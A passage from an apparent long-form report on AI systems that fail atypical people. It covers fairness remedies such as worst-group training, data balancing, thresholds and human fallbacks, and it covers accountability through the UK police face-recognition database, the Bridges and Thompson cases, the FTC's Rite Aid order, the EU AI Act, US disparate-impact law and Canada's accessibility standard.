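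Epic disputed Wong's conclusions, arguing that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. In 2022 it released a new version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first. That should help with differences between hospitals, but a patient who is unusual at every hospital will still be unusual in the local data.

### Trials in which AI improved care

Tests like these are designed to find failures and don't show whether patients are better off with AI than without it. In 2024, Han and colleagues reviewed 86 randomised trials and found that 70 reported a positive main result, mostly better diagnosis. In a trial in Taiwan, software warned doctors about patients whose heart tracings suggested a high risk of death. Among the 15,965 patients, 3.6% of those in the group with warnings died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the others.

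Few trials report enough about their participants to show who benefits. Plana and colleagues reviewed 41 trials in 2022 and found that only 11 reported participants' race or ethnicity. Companies also disclose little. *Detection and Validation* cites an analysis in which fewer than 4% of AI medical devices approved in the United States came with information on race or ethnicity, and fewer than 19% with information on age groups.

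Mayo Clinic researchers have published results by race and ethnicity for a model that detects a weak heart from its electrical tracing. They developed the model on patients who were 96% non-Hispanic white, but it ranked patients correctly 93% to 96% of the time in each of five racial and ethnic groups. The test included 651 Black patients and 223 Native Americans. The unrepresentative training set evidently did little harm here, perhaps because the signs of a weak heart are much the same in everyone.

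In a randomised trial of 22,641 patients, the same model raised the share newly diagnosed with a weak heart from 1.6% to 2.1%. Even a trial that large can't show whether a small group benefits, since a group making up 3% of the patients would have only about five new diagnoses without the model and seven with it.

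## Which remedies reduce the errors, and what do they cost?

Developers can often reduce errors for a group they can identify by balancing the training data, or by training the model to do well on its worst-served group. This often makes the system only slightly worse for everyone else. These methods do less for someone who fits no group, who may need a system adapted to them or a way to avoid using it. Many remedies also move errors from some people to others, so choosing a remedy partly means deciding who should bear the errors.

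### Asking disabled people first

A design flaw, such as a door that someone with a tremor can't use, costs least to fix before the door is built. In a 2024 guide, Accessibility Standards Canada recommends involving disabled people as planners, designers and testers, and paying them fairly for testing. The guide doesn't include a measured effect on error rates. Consultation doesn't catch every problem, since Starship had worked with disability organisations before its robot blocked a curb ramp in Pittsburgh.

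A company could measure how much each redesign helps by asking disabled testers to write 50 tasks and counting how many the system fails before and after the change. A system that passes all 50 could still fail someone whose needs none of the testers shared.

### Collecting the right data

Targeted data collection works best when a group is scarce in the training data but its members have something in common. Further training on impaired speech more than halved the error rate in the Speech Accessibility Project's competition. The 524 speakers recorded an average of about 48 minutes each, which can be a lot of work for someone who finds speaking difficult. The recordings also link a recognisable voice to a medical condition.

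The work of finding examples increases quickly as they get rarer. In the California science test that Wang and colleagues studied, about 14% of answers came from English learners, and on a typical question fewer than 4% of those got the top mark. Markers would have to read about 3,700 randomly chosen answers to find 20 top-mark answers from English learners, or about 530 if they read only English learners' answers.

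Wang and colleagues compared several ways of adding 20 top-scoring English learners' answers to the training data. The table shows how much the model widened the existing gap in top marks between English learners and other students, averaged over five questions.

| Answers added | Gap added by the model (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.2 |
| Real answers | 0.9 |
| Copies of answers already in the data | 1.2 |
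| AI paraphrases of those answers | 1.3 |
| AI-written answers in English learners' style | 0.7 |

For the last row, GPT-4o rewrote the scientific content of other students' top-scoring answers in the style of English learners, and a second program discarded answers that looked artificial. The results varied widely between runs, so the rewritten answers' apparent advantage over real ones may be due to chance. The method also requires separating what students know from how they write. Generating data for other kinds of difference has a further limit, because a developer can't generate footage of an unusual way of moving without knowing that somebody moves that way.

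Groups don't always need equal shares of the data. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed a mathematical model with four groups. Equal shares gave an average accuracy of 92.1% across the groups, but a tenth of the mixtures of the groups' data they tried reached at least 91.8%. They also worked out which changes to a mixture should raise accuracy fastest, which could save a developer from recruiting people whose data would add little. The calculation assumes that the model's internal features follow bell curves.

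### Training for the worst-served group

Developers can also change what training tries to achieve. *Worst-group training* chooses the model f that solves

minimise over f: max over g of R_g(f),

where R_g(f) is the error of model f on group g. Take the earlier change to the face-recognition door, which helps the badly covered users at a small cost to everyone else.

| Model | Error for 9,800 well-covered users | Error for 200 badly covered users | People shut out |
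| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 1.5% | 30% | 207 |
| New | 2% | 10% | 216 |

Average-error training rejects the new model, but worst-group training picks it because its highest group error is 10% instead of 30%.

Worst-group training can also greatly increase the total error. In the earlier camera example, it would lower the camera from 150 cm to 130 cm, halfway between the heights that wheelchair users and everyone else need. The camera would then be 20 cm off for everybody, and the total error for the 100 users would rise from 400 cm to 2,000 cm.

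*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested a method that trains networks to minimise error on the worst-served group rather than average error. The task was to recognise blond hair in the CelebA photographs, where blond men are the scarce group. With ordinary settings, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% under both kinds of training, because the networks had memorised the training photographs and no group had any training errors left to reduce. When the researchers stopped training early, worst-group accuracy was 88.3% with the new method and 25.0% with average-error training. Overall accuracy was lower with the new method, at 91.8% compared with 94.6%.

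A simpler method does nearly as well on most tests. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues discarded examples at random until every group was the same size as the smallest. The table gives accuracy for the worst-served group.

| Task | Average-error training | Balanced by discarding data | Worst-group training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
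| Blond hair (CelebA) | 79.7% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Birds on land or water (Waterbirds) | 85.5% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| Contradictory sentences (MultiNLI) | 67.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| Abusive comments (CivilComments) | 61.3% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| Average | 73.5% | 78.8% | 80.5% |

Balancing CelebA required discarding 97% of the photographs but raised worst-group accuracy by about six points. Worst-group training was clearly better than balancing only on MultiNLI. Average-error training also did far better on CelebA in Idrissi and colleagues' study than in the earlier one, probably in part because they chose each method's settings by its results for the worst-served group. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

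Choosing settings this way requires knowing which group each test example belongs to, but developers may not need group labels for all their data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) studied a method that takes little computation and retrains only the last layer of a network on a smaller set of examples. It helped mainly when that set was better balanced than the original data, so developers could label groups in the smaller set alone.

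Software can also infer the groups, which could spare people from disclosing a disability. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports that one method's accuracy on the worst-performing group averaged 72.6% across five tabular datasets with inferred groups, slightly below the 73.7% it averaged with recorded groups.

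All these methods depend on a group looking much the same in use as it did in training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rare group of bird photographs, and worst-group accuracy fell notably for most existing methods. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest also leaves too little data when that group is tiny. With 60 groups and five people in the smallest, only 300 people would remain.

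### Equality by making some people worse off

Many fairness methods aim for equal error rates instead of a low error rate for the worst-served group. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object that a system can equalize error rates by performing worse for the better-served group, which they call *levelling down*.

Their example is cancer screening. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white patients will develop lung cancer, and a model flags 60 of the Black patients and 80 of the white patients. The developers lower the threshold for Black patients until the model flags 70, and decide that going further would cause too many false alarms. They could equalise the rates by raising the threshold for white patients until the model flags 70 of them too. The model would then miss ten more white patients, and no Black patient would benefit.

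Fairness software can make results worse for the better-off group without anyone intending it. The software typically looks for the most accurate model among those that treat groups equally. Changing the decisions the model is least sure about reduces accuracy the least, so the software changes doubtful cases in both groups, raising one group's rate and lowering the other's until they match. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, both narrowed the gap partly by lowering the better-off group's rate. Developers who report only the gap may not notice, because the gap is zero whether both groups have a detection rate of 50% or 90%.

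Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. A minimum of 70% would allow the screening model to flag 70 Black and 80 white patients. Somebody still has to choose the minimum, and reaching it may cause more false alarms.

Well-served patients may have little reason to demand a better model, as a defender of equality could reply, but that is a poor reason to miss their cancers. The objection to levelling down is weaker when a resource is limited, because one group's loss then makes the other's gain possible. If a hospital can scan only 150 people, offering more scans to one group means offering fewer to the other.

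### Looking for people unlike past successes

In University Affairs' *The tyranny of the average*, Treviranus criticises hiring tools for filtering out people who differ from past successful employees. She proposes using "data exploration" instead of "data exploitation" to find perspectives that an organisation lacks.

The best evidence for something similar comes from Li, Raymond and Bergman (2021), in *Hiring as Exploration*. Their algorithm chooses applicants to interview by

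score = estimated chance of being hired + bonus for uncertainty.

Suppose an applicant who resembles many earlier ones has an estimated chance of 12% and a bonus of 1 point, for a score of 13, while an unusual applicant has an estimated chance of 9% and a bonus of 6 points, for a score of 15. The algorithm chooses the unusual applicant and learns from the result, whereas a standard algorithm would always choose the first applicant.

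The researchers tested this on nearly 90,000 past applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, finance and data science, according to Eastwood's *Exploration-based algorithms can improve hiring quality and diversity*.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Interviewees hired (estimated for the algorithms) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's staff | 10% | 10% |
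| Standard algorithm | 2% | 24% |
| Standard algorithm, updated with new results | 5% | 35% |
| Exploration algorithm | 24% | 33% |

Compared with the best standard algorithm, exploration lowered the hiring rate by at most about two percentage points and selected far more Black and Hispanic applicants. But the researchers had to estimate how applicants whom the company never interviewed would have done. They also defined success as receiving and accepting a job offer, so an algorithm could learn to avoid people whom biased interviewers reject.

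The study measured race and gender, not disability. A company benefits from exploration because interviewing one applicant helps it learn about similar ones, but there may be no applicants similar to an outlier. The algorithm also looks for uncertainty, whereas Treviranus wants systems to look for missing qualities, which someone would first have to define.

In *We Count*, Treviranus describes her "lawnmower of justice" experiment, which cuts the top off the bell curve so that people gain no advantage from being similar to many others. If a data set has 900 typical and 100 unusual people, keeping only 100 of the typical ones raises the unusual share from 10% to 50%. She reports that systems that give weight to people at the edge of the curve adapt better to change, but she calls this a very early model and gives no figures. Idrissi and colleagues' balancing results support a similar idea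 for known groups.

### Who pays for a stricter threshold

Changing a threshold takes less work than retraining a model, but it reduces one kind of error by increasing another. In the earlier face matcher, pairs of photos of different people score 0 on average in group A and 1 in group B, while pairs of photos of the same person score 6 on average in both.

| Threshold | False matches in A | False matches in B | False rejections in A | False rejections in B |
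| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 for both | 0.13% | 2.3% | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| 4 for both | 0.003% | 0.13% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 for A, 4 for B | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

If the matcher controls a door, a stricter common threshold shuts out 17 times as many genuine users in both groups. Separate thresholds avoid this increase for group A, but giving group B equal protection against impostors still means shutting out its genuine users more often.

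When a police search misses a match, police lose a lead. A stricter common threshold means losing leads in both groups, and UK police chiefs reversed their move to a stricter threshold after forces complained. With separate thresholds, police lose leads only about suspects in group B, so people harmed by those suspects may be less likely to see an arrest.

Separate thresholds also require the system to know each person's group. Police often don't know who is in a picture, and software may guess the person's group wrongly. Separate thresholds may also raise legal problems, since Li, Raymond and Bergman describe using race and gender as inputs to a hiring algorithm as a legal grey area in the United States. Better software can reduce both kinds of error by moving the scores of genuine pairs and strangers further apart, as Idemia's did in the British test.

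### Adapting to one person

A system that serves the same person repeatedly can adapt to that person, as when a speech recogniser is trained further on one user's recordings. In Google's tests on impaired speech, personal models stayed more accurate than a general model, even after researchers had added impaired speech to the general model's training data. This remedy suits outliers because it does not require data from people who resemble them. However, users must supply recordings, usually with correct transcripts, and may have to do so again if their speech changes.

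A door could use a different threshold for each tenant. Suppose the face of a tenant in group A has changed so much since registration that genuine scores average 4 instead of 6. At a threshold of 4, the door rejects half of this tenant's attempts. Lowering the threshold to 2 for this tenant alone cuts the rejection rate to 2.3%, but a stranger from group A who claims to be the tenant now gets in 2.3% of the time instead of 0.003%. A new reference photograph could solve the problem without that risk, at least until the tenant's face changes again.

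Personal adaptation doesn't help someone whom the system meets only once. A car usually knows nothing about the individual crossing in front of it.

### Letting the system decline to decide

A system can pass a case to a person when its confidence is low, or when the internal features of an input are far from those of its training examples. Suppose the door refers some of its rejections to a guard, who corrects every mistake among them. Suppose also that the software is unsure about most of its mistakes with typical users but confident about most of its mistakes with unusual ones.

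| Users | Shut out without a guard | Let in by the guard | Still shut out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9,800 well covered | 147 | 120 | 27 (0.3%) |
| 200 badly covered | 60 | 12 | 48 (24%) |

The guard is clearly worth having, since it cuts the number of people shut out from 207 to 75. But badly covered users are now 87 times as likely as other users to be shut out, up from 20 times.

The numbers are invented, but there is good reason to expect this pattern. A detector of unfamiliar cases often relies on the same internal features as the model, and those features can make an unusual person look ordinary. Developers can make the detector more sensitive, but if it then refers one user in ten, the guard will have to check 1,000 of the 10,000 people, and some unusual users may have to wait every day.

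The door could also have a help button, or call the guard after two failed attempts. Neither requires the software to detect its own errors. There is no time to get human help in a moving car, so the car has to slow down when its software's confidence is low.

### A route that uses no AI

When a system keeps failing people, they need an alternative, such as a key, a PIN or a conversation with staff. According to the Canadian guide, organisations should make the alternative as quick and complete as the automated service, and should not discourage people from choosing it.

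Staff are the main cost. If each failure takes three minutes to resolve, helping all 207 people takes about ten hours per 10,000 entries. But a guard has to be available the whole time, because nobody knows when the next failure will happen. Paying the guard removes much of the saving from an automatic door. A key is much cheaper, although someone can steal it.

An official alternative may also be unavailable in practice, as some women in India found when they lost their food rations because face scans failed. People make mistakes too, including the officers who arrested Alvi Choudhury. Staff are more useful if they can consider other evidence, such as an identity card, and have the authority to overrule the system.

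### Users who correct the system themselves

Most of these remedies depend on the organisation that runs the system. Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager (2026), in *Test-Time Collective Action*, propose one that doesn't. They imagine a photo-sharing site whose software mislabels some users' pictures, so that the pictures don't appear in the right searches. The users can't change the software, but they can change what they upload:

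1. They send the site a collection of public pictures and record its answers.
2. They train their own imitation of the site's model on those answers.
3. For each badly recognised category y, they find a faint pattern, δ_y, that makes the imitation more likely to choose y.
4. Each user adds the pattern for the correct category to a picture before uploading it.

The uploaded picture is x + δ_y, where x is the original and δ_y is the added pattern. In tests on pictures of everyday things, the pattern changed each pixel by at most 3% of the full brightness range.

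One test used the 10 worst-recognised categories out of 100. After the group had sent the site 500 pictures, its patterns gave an accuracy of 57%, which levelled off at 83% with 22,000 pictures. Users acting alone could reach 98% by each testing many small changes to their own picture, but 1,000 of them needed about 2.3 million queries in total. At one query limit, three people pooling their efforts could match the results of users acting alone, but it took 37 when those users had a more efficient method.

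A serious limitation is that users must already know the right answer to choose a pattern, so their choice partly determines the label. In a test where the software labelled faces male or female, the pattern for the correct label produced that label almost every time, but the pattern for the wrong label also produced the wrong label 65% to 85% of the time. The gap between the two success rates was much larger for everyday objects. A photo-sharing site could get a similar benefit more simply by letting users correct its labels.

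The method suits few of the systems that do the most harm. At a locked door it could help impostors get in, and a pedestrian can't edit a car's camera image. A company can also defend against the method, though the defence that Bhange and colleagues tested made the software less accurate for the badly served group. They add that higher accuracy is the wrong goal when the task itself is harmful, as assigning people a gender from their faces can be. Users may then do better to refuse or opt out.

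## Who is accountable when a system fails someone it was not built for?

The organisation that uses a faulty system is usually the easiest to hold responsible, because it chose the system and dealt with the person harmed. In Britain, a public body must check for bias even if someone else wrote the software. Other duties are weaker or haven't taken effect. The EU has postponed its rules on training data until at least December 2027, the US government has told its agencies to give unintended discrimination a low priority, and Canada's standard is voluntary. Two of the best-known British claims ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the errors were unlawful.

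### How blame moves along the chain

One party supplies the data, a developer trains the model, a buyer chooses it, an operator runs it, and a human reviewer may check the results. Each of them controls part of the outcome and can blame someone else for the rest. The table shows how this could work for the UK's police database.

| Role | Who fills it | What they control | Whom they could blame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
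| Data supplier | Whoever provided the training photographs | Which faces the model learns from | The developer, who selected the data |
| Developer | Cognitec | How well the software separates similar faces | The buyer, who kept an old version |
| Buyer | The Home Office | Which software police use | The police, who chose the threshold |
| Operator | Police chiefs and forces | The threshold and the quality of the probe | The reviewers, who should catch mistakes |
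| Reviewer | Trained operators and investigating officers | Whether a candidate becomes a suspect | The software, which suggested the face |

Most of these excuses would be partly true, which is why they work. After Alvi Choudhury's mistaken arrest, Thames Valley Police cited both its officers' judgement and possible bias in the software.

The person supervising an AI system can also be blamed when it fails. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg after its software failed to predict her path. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators had found that the driver was looking at a phone, so the driver shared responsibility, but hadn't written the software.

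### Who knew about the bias in the police database

Responsibility also depends on who knew of a problem and could have acted. The dates below come from a minister's answer published by Parallel Parliament, documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, and the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| March 2024 | The National Physical Laboratory gave the Home Office draft findings of possible bias |
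| September 2024 | Police chiefs learned of the bias; they raised the threshold, then reversed the change a month later |
| October 2024 | Home Office ministers learned of the bias |
| April 2025 | The laboratory delivered its final report |
| Late November 2025 | The ICO, which regulates data protection, learned of the bias |
| December 2025 | The Home Office published the findings |

The ICO said it was "disappointing that we had not previously been told about this", despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics, told Wilding and Boffey that meaningful oversight depends on timely publication.

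The Home Office had a reason to be careful with a draft, and it discussed the findings with the laboratory and policing experts. That explains the delay in disclosure during the 13 months before the final report better than during the eight months after it, and it doesn't explain why officials couldn't tell the regulator in confidence. Until December 2025, a suspect's lawyer had no public test result to cite when questioning a match from the current software.

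In January 2026 an MP asked whether anyone had estimated how many people the software might have misidentified. In an answer dated 8 January, the day police arrested Choudhury, the minister gave no estimate and said that human checks had always been in place to minimise the risk of investigating the wrong person.

### The duty to check for bias

Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires British public bodies to consider how their actions affect equality. They must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, including by race, sex and disability. In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal applied this duty to face recognition.

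Ed Bridges, of Cardiff, objected to live police cameras that had been near him while he was shopping and later at a protest. The court ruled in his favour on three of five grounds, one of which was that South Wales Police had never tried to find out whether its software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, which the judges found understandable, but they held that this didn't release the force from its own duty to check.

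The force also argued that an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it. The court held that this wasn't enough, since people make mistakes too, especially when they identify faces.

Bridges didn't have to prove that the software was biased, and the court made no finding that it was, so the duty is useful to people who can't get a company's test data. But the duty only requires an organisation to investigate and consider bias, not to achieve equal error rates. An organisation can find a bias, consider it carefully and keep using the system. The Home Office did commission tests of the national database, so a claim like Bridges's would have to argue that this response was inadequate, which no court has ruled on.

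The duty doesn't generally apply to private companies such as shops, and it is only as effective as the checks it leads to. In March 2026, almost six years after *Bridges*, the ICO was still telling police forces that they should all test routinely for bias, whether from the design, the training data or the choice of people on a watchlist.

### What the High Court decided in 2026

In February 2024, live face recognition cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to his brother, who was on a police watchlist. Officers stopped him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy on live face recognition but lost in April 2026.

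The claimants argued that the police policy on live face recognition gave officers so much freedom over where to use the cameras and whom to look for that it breached the rights to privacy, free expression and assembly. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the policy could leave officers some discretion as long as its rules were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The policy allows the cameras in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect events and important sites, and where police have intelligence that a wanted person will be there. It also lists who can go on a watchlist and requires senior approval. In *Bridges*, by contrast, South Wales Police had no clear criteria for who could be on a watchlist or where the cameras could go.

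The main dispute was over crime hotspots. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) explains that police divide London into small hexagons and score each one using three years of crime data. A hexagon in the top quarter for its local command area counts as a hotspot. Because the ranking is local, every command area has hotspots, even if it has little crime. Police may also draw on "operational experience", which the claimants called subjective. The court took the phrase to mean the force's collective, evidence-based knowledge rather than one officer's hunch.

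The ruling doesn't settle whether the cameras discriminate. The claimants didn't challenge the policy under the equality duty, and the court found that the concerns they did raise weren't enough to make it unlawful. In *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, the law firm CMS interprets the judgment as leaving room for a discrimination claim with proper evidence. Page adds that the court didn't examine whether the cameras are necessary and declined to consider how the policy would apply to permanent cameras.

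Thompson's own case would have been weak evidence of racial bias anyway, because software is more likely to confuse brothers than strangers. He said he would seek to appeal, and no appeal ruling had been reported by early December 2026. Although he lost the argument about the policy, the police paid him a settlement for damages over how officers treated him, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*.

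### Claims for damages and lost work

Choudhury's lawyers are seeking damages from Thames Valley Police on grounds of false imprisonment, data protection, the right to private life and the Equality Act, according to Doughty Street's *Automated facial recognition software*. No outcome had been reported by early December 2026.

These claims need different evidence. For false imprisonment, police must show that they had reasonable grounds to suspect him and that the arrest was necessary. The court can decide this from what the officers knew, including how little he resembled the man on camera, without any statistics about the software. An indirect discrimination claim concerns a practice that applies to everyone but puts one group at a disadvantage without good justification. The laboratory's finding of far more false matches for Asian people than for white people could matter a great deal to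 that claim, although the police could reply that the laboratory's test differed from real searches.

Pa Edrissa Manjang, the courier who lost access to Uber Eats after a failed selfie check, brought a race discrimination claim in an employment tribunal. The tribunal refused Uber's request to throw the case out. Uber settled in March 2024, before a 17-day final hearing scheduled for that November.

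A settlement can be the best result for the person who brought the claim, since it pays sooner and removes the risk of losing. It is less useful to the next courier with a similar claim, because no judge examined the software's error rates or decided whether Uber had done enough to check them.

### The Rite Aid order

Regulators can act where individuals don't sue. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, announced an order banning the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security. US law lets the FTC stop a business practice as "unfair" if it causes substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it.

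From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used cameras in hundreds of stores to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that staff followed customers, searched them or accused them in front of others. In one case, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas. The FTC also alleged that the company hadn't tested the system's accuracy before using it and had uploaded poor-quality pictures to it.

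According to the complaint, one supplier's contract gave no warranty of accuracy. The developer thereby passed responsibility to the buyer, and the FTC held the buyer responsible. The complaint also says that over five days the system matched a single picture to people in more than 130 stores, producing over 900 alerts. Anyone who looked at the log could have seen that one person could not have triggered all those alerts, even without knowing any customer's race.

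Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had tried the technology in only a limited number of stores and had stopped years earlier. The order also required the company to delete the pictures and any software derived from them. But the order came more than three years after Rite Aid turned the cameras off, and the company closed its last stores in 2025, so the ban serves mainly as a warning to other retailers.

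### What the EU requires of training data

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers before anyone comes to harm. Article 10 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing, hiring and public benefits. Their training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people the system is for, and as complete and free of errors as possible. The data must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system. Developers must look for and take steps to correct gaps in the data, as well as biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

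These rules work better for groups that are rare in the data than for individual outliers. A data set can be representative of a city's pedestrians without including anyone who moves backwards in a wheelchair.

Looking for bias often requires sensitive data, such as a person's ethnicity or health, whose use European data protection law restricts. Article 4a of the EU AI Act, added in 2026, allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. They must also limit access to the sensitive data, record their reasons for using it, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

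The last two conditions protect people, but they can also make systems harder to test. An outside auditor may be unable to check the developer's results on the same data, and a developer who deletes the data after one correction can't use them to test the next version.

The 2026 change extends the exception to other developers and to organisations that only use AI. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that organisations using AI can cause bias too, and gives the example of tools that score permit applications. But Article 4a doesn't oblige this wider group to look for bias, so a company can avoid learning about it by not testing. EU data protection bodies had urged lawmakers to keep the exception narrow, according to the National Law Review.

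The same regulation delayed the duties for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates:

- For systems used in areas such as policing, hiring and public benefits, the duties start on 2 December 2027, not 2 August 2026.
- For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.
- Systems already on the market when the December 2027 duties start are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

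Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because the technical standards companies need to follow weren't ready. The exemption still discourages companies from making major updates, even though updates are often how errors get fixed. A company that sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can avoid the duties for as long as it doesn't substantially change the tool.

Several systems that fail unusual people also fall outside these rules. The Act's high-risk list excludes biometric checks that only confirm a person's claimed identity, so a door that compares a tenant's face with one stored record would probably not be high-risk. Cars fall mainly under vehicle safety law. The 2026 regulation also moved machinery, which probably includes delivery robots, to a part of the Act with fewer duties.

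### Unintended discrimination in the United States

American law distinguishes intentional discrimination from *disparate impact*, where a neutral rule harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. Biased software usually raises the second problem, since developers rarely set out to exclude anyone. A traditional rule of thumb in employment looks for a group whose success rate is below 80% of the best-performing group's. If employees had to pass the face-recognition door to get work, the badly covered group would fail this test:

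70% / 98.5% = 71%.

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order told agencies to give such cases low priority and to review existing rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In December the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organisations it funds, including many police forces.

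Supporters of the order argue that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to hire by race to avoid lawsuits. That risk is real if employers respond to a racial gap in hiring by adjusting the numbers. It is less of a problem when the remedy is to fix a camera that can't detect someone's face.

Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue without the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's help. People affected by biased police software have less recourse. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals can't sue over disparate impact under the civil rights law on federal funding, so they had relied on the government to enforce it. States can fill part of the gap. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect.

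Developers may also face private lawsuits. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday after more than 100 employers that used its hiring tools rejected him. In 2024 a federal judge allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The judge didn't decide whether the software discriminated, but the ruling means a supplier can sometimes be held responsible for the results along with its customers.

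### Canada's standard for outliers

Canada's national standard, CAN-ASC-6.2:2025, addresses outliers more directly than any of these laws. Under the standard, organisations must not subject disabled people to AI-assisted decisions without their informed consent and an equivalent alternative, because Accessibility Standards Canada doesn't expect representing disabled people proportionally in the data to solve the problem.

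The standard includes an example very similar to the face-recognition door. A data set contains the faces of 100,000 people, more than 90% of them without disabilities. The standard allows it to be used to help flight attendants check passport photographs, as long as staff can identify people themselves without delay, but not to control entry to a building with no human oversight and no way to bypass the system.

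The standard is also meant to prevent the blame-shifting described above. Organisations must maintain a traceable chain of human responsibility and publish the names and contact details of the people accountable for a system. Neutral experts must check a system before an organisation buys it, and the contract must allow the buyer to end it if the system stops meeting the standard. Organisations must also keep a public register of harms and contested decisions, which might have brought Rite Aid's 900 alerts or a disputed police match to light much sooner.

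The requirements in Canada's accessibility standard for artificial intelligence apply only to organisations that choose to follow it, because Accessibility Standards Canada has no power to enforce them. In *Canada Releases Accessibility Standard for Artificial Intelligence*, the law firm Baker Botts expects buyers to start writing the requirements into contracts anyway. The government could also use regulations to make the standard binding on federally regulated organisations.

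Some of the standard's requirements would be hard to meet. A driverless car can't ask a pedestrian for informed consent. If an organisation offers an alternative only to disabled people, it has to find out who is disabled. The standard partly avoids this by requiring organisations to offer the alternative to everyone a decision affects.

### Who should carry the duty?

These cases most strongly support a duty to test systems by group before use. Rite Aid could have found many of its errors with a trial, and South Wales Police lost in court because it hadn't checked for bias. The developer is usually best placed to run a large test, which may need hundreds of people from each group, and the buyer can then run a smaller one on site. But testing alone isn't enough. In the case of the police database, the laboratory found the bias, but most of the people who could have pressed for a remedy didn't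 learn of it for more than a year. The duty would also need to include telling the regulator promptly and explaining in public why the system is still in use.

If the operator has to pay for errors, the person harmed knows whom to sue and doesn't have to work out which company caused the error. The operator can then try to recover the money from the developer, unless their contract rules that out. But few people sue over small harms, so regulators are needed for those cases. Suppose a shop's cameras cause 1,000 false accusations a year, and each does £500 worth of harm. If one person in 100 wins compensation, the shop pays £5,000 for £500,000 of harm, and has no financial reason to spend £50,000 on a better system.

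Developers will bear more liability in the EU under new product liability rules, which cover software and apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Someone hit by a delivery robot can then claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence, though they must still show that the robot was defective. The rules cover injury and damaged property, but not losing a job or being refused rations.

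Governments and companies mention human review more often than any other safeguard. It helps less when reviewers look only at the same evidence as the software. Suppose face search software returns 1,000 wrong candidates, and each of two reviewers would reject 90% of them. If their mistakes are independent, ten wrong candidates get through. If the second reviewer usually makes the same mistakes as the first, and rejects only 20% of the 100 that remain, 80 get through. The AI Act will require two people to separately verify matches from face searches, but countries can exempt their police where they consider this disproportionate. Review also makes it easy to blame a junior employee for a system that somebody more senior bought.

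Some campaigners want to ban certain uses. The EU has banned live face recognition by police in public places since February 2025, with exceptions such as finding kidnap victims and preventing terrorist attacks. In August 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation and seven other groups asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt its plans for live face recognition (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*). Big Brother Watch, one of the seven, has elsewhere accepted the use of face recognition in the most serious cases.

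The case for banning facial recognition depends on what is wrong with it. Better software may solve the problem of unequal errors, as Idemia's did on good photographs. But it won't help if the objection is to the amount of scanning, which Big Brother Watch puts at 4.2 million faces by police in London in a year, and it may encourage more. A ban protects people who differ from the training data without anyone having to measure their error rate, but it also prevents the arrests that correct matches make possible. Much less is lost by banning facial recognition on a locked door, because a key would do the same job.

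### When only one person is harmed

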